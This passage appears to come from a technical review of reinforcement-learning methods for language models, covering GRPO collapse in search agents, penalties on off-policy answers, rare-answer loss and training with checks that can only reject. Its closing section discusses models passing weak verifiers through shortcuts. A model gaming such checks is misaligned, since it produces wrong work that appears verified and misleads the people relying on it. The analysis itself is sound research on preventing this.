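Nearly correct answers can also be the most useful ones to penalise. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that they give a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Both findings can be true if the useful information is in the step where a nearly correct answer goes wrong and the harm comes from penalising the steps before it. That would be a reason to reduce the penalty on particular tokens rather than discard nearly correct answers.

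### Collapse in models that search

The same problem can be much more serious when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (earlier titled *On GRPO Collapse in Search-R1*), Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Search-R1, which trains a model to answer questions by writing search queries and reading the results. The loss covers the model's own text but not the retrieved passages. Ordinary GRPO training collapsed within 300 steps for all four Qwen2.5 models they tried, which had 3 or 7 billion parameters.

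In the run described in most detail, the likelihood of right answers hardly changed at first, while rewards rose. From about step 60 to step 120, it declined slowly while rewards kept improving. The likelihood then fell sharply, the gradients grew very large, and training collapsed.

They identify two causes specific to search:

- **Shared first steps.** By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a right answer's search. GRPO penalised these good searches because the final answer was wrong. The likelihood of the first search fell faster than that of the text after it, and the model eventually began to write random tokens there.
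- **Unfamiliar text.** Retrieved passages differ from what the model would write itself, and it gives lower probability to its own words after reading them. Each further round of searching lowered this probability more. As the derivative of the softmax implies, penalties on improbable tokens produce large gradients.

Deng and colleagues argue that penalties make the model less confident, that its less confident answers produce larger gradients when penalised, and that those gradients reduce its confidence further. They call this cycle a "death spiral". Between training steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the likelihood of right answers for more than half of the questions tested.

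Entropy rose sharply before the search model collapsed, as its predictions spread out. Squeezing would instead have concentrated probability on an already likely output. High entropy was a good sign in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, where the alternatives were plausible, but in the search model the probability eventually spread to nonsense.

The remedy adds a loss term that protects answers with zero or positive advantage. If the log-likelihood of one of the model's actions, such as a search query, has fallen since the previous version of the model, the term penalises the fall on the tokens responsible. Training stayed stable with a weight of 0.2 on this term, but with a weight of 0.01 it collapsed at around step 220 instead of step 200.

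Average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7-billion-parameter base model. Search-R1's developers reported the 35.0% from their best checkpoint before training collapsed, so part of the gain probably comes from being able to train for longer.

The remedy's success doesn't prove that displacement causes the collapse, because almost any term that keeps a model close to an earlier version might stabilise training. Other researchers have blamed small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model on them. PPO also penalises wrong answers but is comparatively stable in the same setting, so penalties can't be the whole cause.

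### Penalties on old answers

Many training systems reuse answers or generate them with a slightly older version of the model, because generating answers is slow and expensive. This makes penalties more dangerous. Suppose that every answer gets the same penalty c. If the answers come from a distribution μ and the model's current distribution is π, a step with learning rate η changes the logit of answer y, on average, by

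η c [ π(y) - μ(y) ]

in a model with an independent logit for each answer. With fresh samples, π and μ are equal and the average change is zero. Now suppose that the old model gave two answers equal probability and the current model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The changes are 0.1ηc and -0.1ηc, so the more likely answer gains even more. At 0.9 and 0.1, they are four times as large. Any drift away from the old model therefore speeds up.

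Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, state the general result in terms of KL divergence. A positive baseline pushes the model away from the distribution that produced the data, without limit, as gradient ascent does. A negative baseline pulls the model towards that distribution.

Their method, TOPR, gives right answers full weight and multiplies the penalty on each wrong answer by

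min( 1, π(y)/μ(y) )

so the penalty fades as the answer becomes less likely than it was when sampled. It fades quickly for long answers. If each token in a hundred-token answer becomes 5% less likely, the weight falls below 0.01. The weight on right answers doesn't fade, which lets the model recover good answers that have become improbable.

Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of its own answers to grade-school maths problems. REINFORCE without any correction improved at first, then collapsed into mostly degenerate text. PPO soon stopped improving because its clipping excluded most of the data. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training only on the right answers was stable but produced a much less accurate model than TOPR.

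They also varied the balance between right and wrong answers. With rewards of 1 and -1 and a baseline c, right answers get a weight of 1 - c and wrong ones 1 + c. Accuracy was highest when right answers had 10–20% of the total weight, whether they made up 10% or 50% of the data. With equal numbers of both, a baseline of 0.7 gives right answers 15% of the weight.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that training on old answers should emphasise successes. Their method, AsymRE, is REINFORCE with advantage r - V, where r is the reward and V is an adjustable baseline. It does not correct for the age of the data. They prove that in a model with independent logits, the result of training on answers from a fixed distribution μ depends on whether V is below the average reward in the data.

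Suppose the old model gave two right answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong answer 0.2. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.8. Their formula gives these probabilities at the end of training:

| Baseline V | First right answer | Second right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

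When the baseline V is 0, training imitates the right answers in their original proportions. When V equals the average reward, the usual choice, the second right answer disappears. With several possible rewards, the surviving answer may not be the best one, and later rounds of sampling can't bring back an answer the model no longer produces. A very low baseline avoids losing answers this way, but training is slow.

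The two papers give different advice because TOPR's penalties fade and AsymRE's do not. TOPR can therefore put most of the weight on wrong answers, while AsymRE needs its baseline to keep the penalties small.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline by some amount is equivalent to adding the ordinary supervised loss on all the old answers, right and wrong, multiplied by that amount. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the same interpretation. AsymRE may therefore work partly because it keeps the model close to the old one, not only because it emphasises successes.

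*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently compared AsymRE with GRPO on seven maths benchmarks, using off-policy data. AsymRE averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%. AsymRE scored higher on four benchmarks, including MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%), but lower on all three competition sets (AMC23, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025).

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, but this doesn't keep the loss balanced on old data. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that each advantage multiplies the log-probability of an answer under the current model. Even if the advantages add up to zero, the upward and downward contributions to the loss no longer cancel once the right and wrong answers have drifted to different likelihoods.

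### Rare right answers and diversity

Even with fresh samples, GRPO can lose right answers that the model rarely gives. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this risk arises. Let P be the model's chance of answering correctly, and let t be its chance of giving some rare kind of right answer. In a group of N samples, the probability that GRPO makes an update but the rare kind doesn't appear is

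(1 - t)^N - (P - t)^N - (1 - P)^N

With P = 0.5 and t = 0.02, the results are:

| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the rare answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 48% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 128 | 8% |

Very small groups of sampled answers are often all right or all wrong, in which case GRPO makes no update. Very large groups usually include even a rare right answer. The commonly used sizes in between are the riskiest for the rare answer, because updates are frequent and usually raise the probability of common right answers and lower that of the rare one. This can happen even while the total probability of a right answer increases.

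F-GRPO multiplies all the advantages in a group by (1 - f)^γ, where f is the fraction of right answers and γ is a positive constant. With γ = 1 and seven right answers out of eight, the advantage of each right answer shrinks from 0.38 to 0.05, and that of the wrong answer from -2.65 to -0.33. Questions the model mostly gets wrong keep most of their influence.

In Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, this change to GRPO raised average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. The same change raised it from 69.3% to 72.5% for DAPO and from 73.2% to 76.8% for CISPO, two relatives of GRPO. The gains required no extra samples.

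These results make it less clear that penalties preserve diversity. F-GRPO improved pass@256 while weakening the penalties on easy questions, and Zhu and colleagues improved it by weakening only the reinforcement of right answers. Both methods reinforce common right answers less, which may matter more than the strength of the penalties. In the TOPR experiments, however, adding wrong answers to the training data reduced the number of test questions for which the model found few or no right answers, compared with training on right answers alone.

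Penalising wrong answers evidently doesn't stop GRPO from narrowing a model's output. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured the variety among eight answers from a Qwen2.5 model, using a score based on their equations. GRPO reduced the score on all six maths benchmarks, from 0.59 to 0.38 on the easiest and from 0.48 to 0.44 on a benchmark of olympiad problems.

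Such direct measures are useful because pass@k doesn't measure variety on any one question. A model that knew only one method for each problem and always applied it correctly would score perfectly. Plyusov and colleagues also found that pass@k can fall in a maze task where each maze has only one correct route. A decline can therefore mean that the model has stopped solving some problems, without having lost alternative solutions to the others. The methods differ little for a user who takes one answer. In the MATH experiment, negative-only training, GRPO and PPO all scored within a percentage point of one another at k = 1.

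### When a check can only reject

Many checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes a few public tests may also have bugs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measures this asymmetry for several kinds of check. The table gives figures for answers by Qwen3-4B before training.

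| Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Puzzle constraints, ZebraLogic | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| The model's own search for errors, OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

GRPO rewards every accepted answer, including those that pass by a shortcut. Negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO) trains only on the rejected ones. It uses the NPO loss from unlearning, whose penalty shrinks as the model makes an answer less likely than the reference model does, and multiplies this loss by the share of accepted answers in the group. If two out of eight answers pass, the penalty on each of the other six is scaled to a quarter.

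If no answer to a question passes, NOPO skips the question. Xu and colleagues reason that a group of failures doesn't show where the removed probability should go. The arithmetic of constant penalties supports this: if the model always fails on a question, penalising all its fresh answers equally has an average effect of zero, so the update is pure noise.

They trained two Qwen3 models on coding, logic and maths tasks using only these imperfect checks. The table shows average pass@16 over five benchmarks. Weighted REINFORCE, Zhu and colleagues' method, keeps a small weight on right answers.

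| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.85 | 44.94 |
| GRPO | 48.93 | 48.27 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 50.69 | 48.84 |
| NOPO | 52.86 | 52.13 |

NOPO had the best score in nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was OlympiadBench with the 8-billion-parameter model, where GRPO scored 76.97% and NOPO 76.52%. The model's own search for errors caught only about 9% of its wrong answers there, which left the least to penalise.

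NOPO still leaves an incentive to exploit a weak check. Before the weights fade, lowering the total probability of rejected answers has roughly the same effect, on average, as raising that of accepted ones, which include the shortcuts. But NOPO doesn't directly raise a shortcut's probability when the model happens to sample it, so the model is less likely to come to favour it by chance. If most accepted answers are wrong, as with the puzzle constraints, much of the removed probability could still go to wrong answers that the check accepts.
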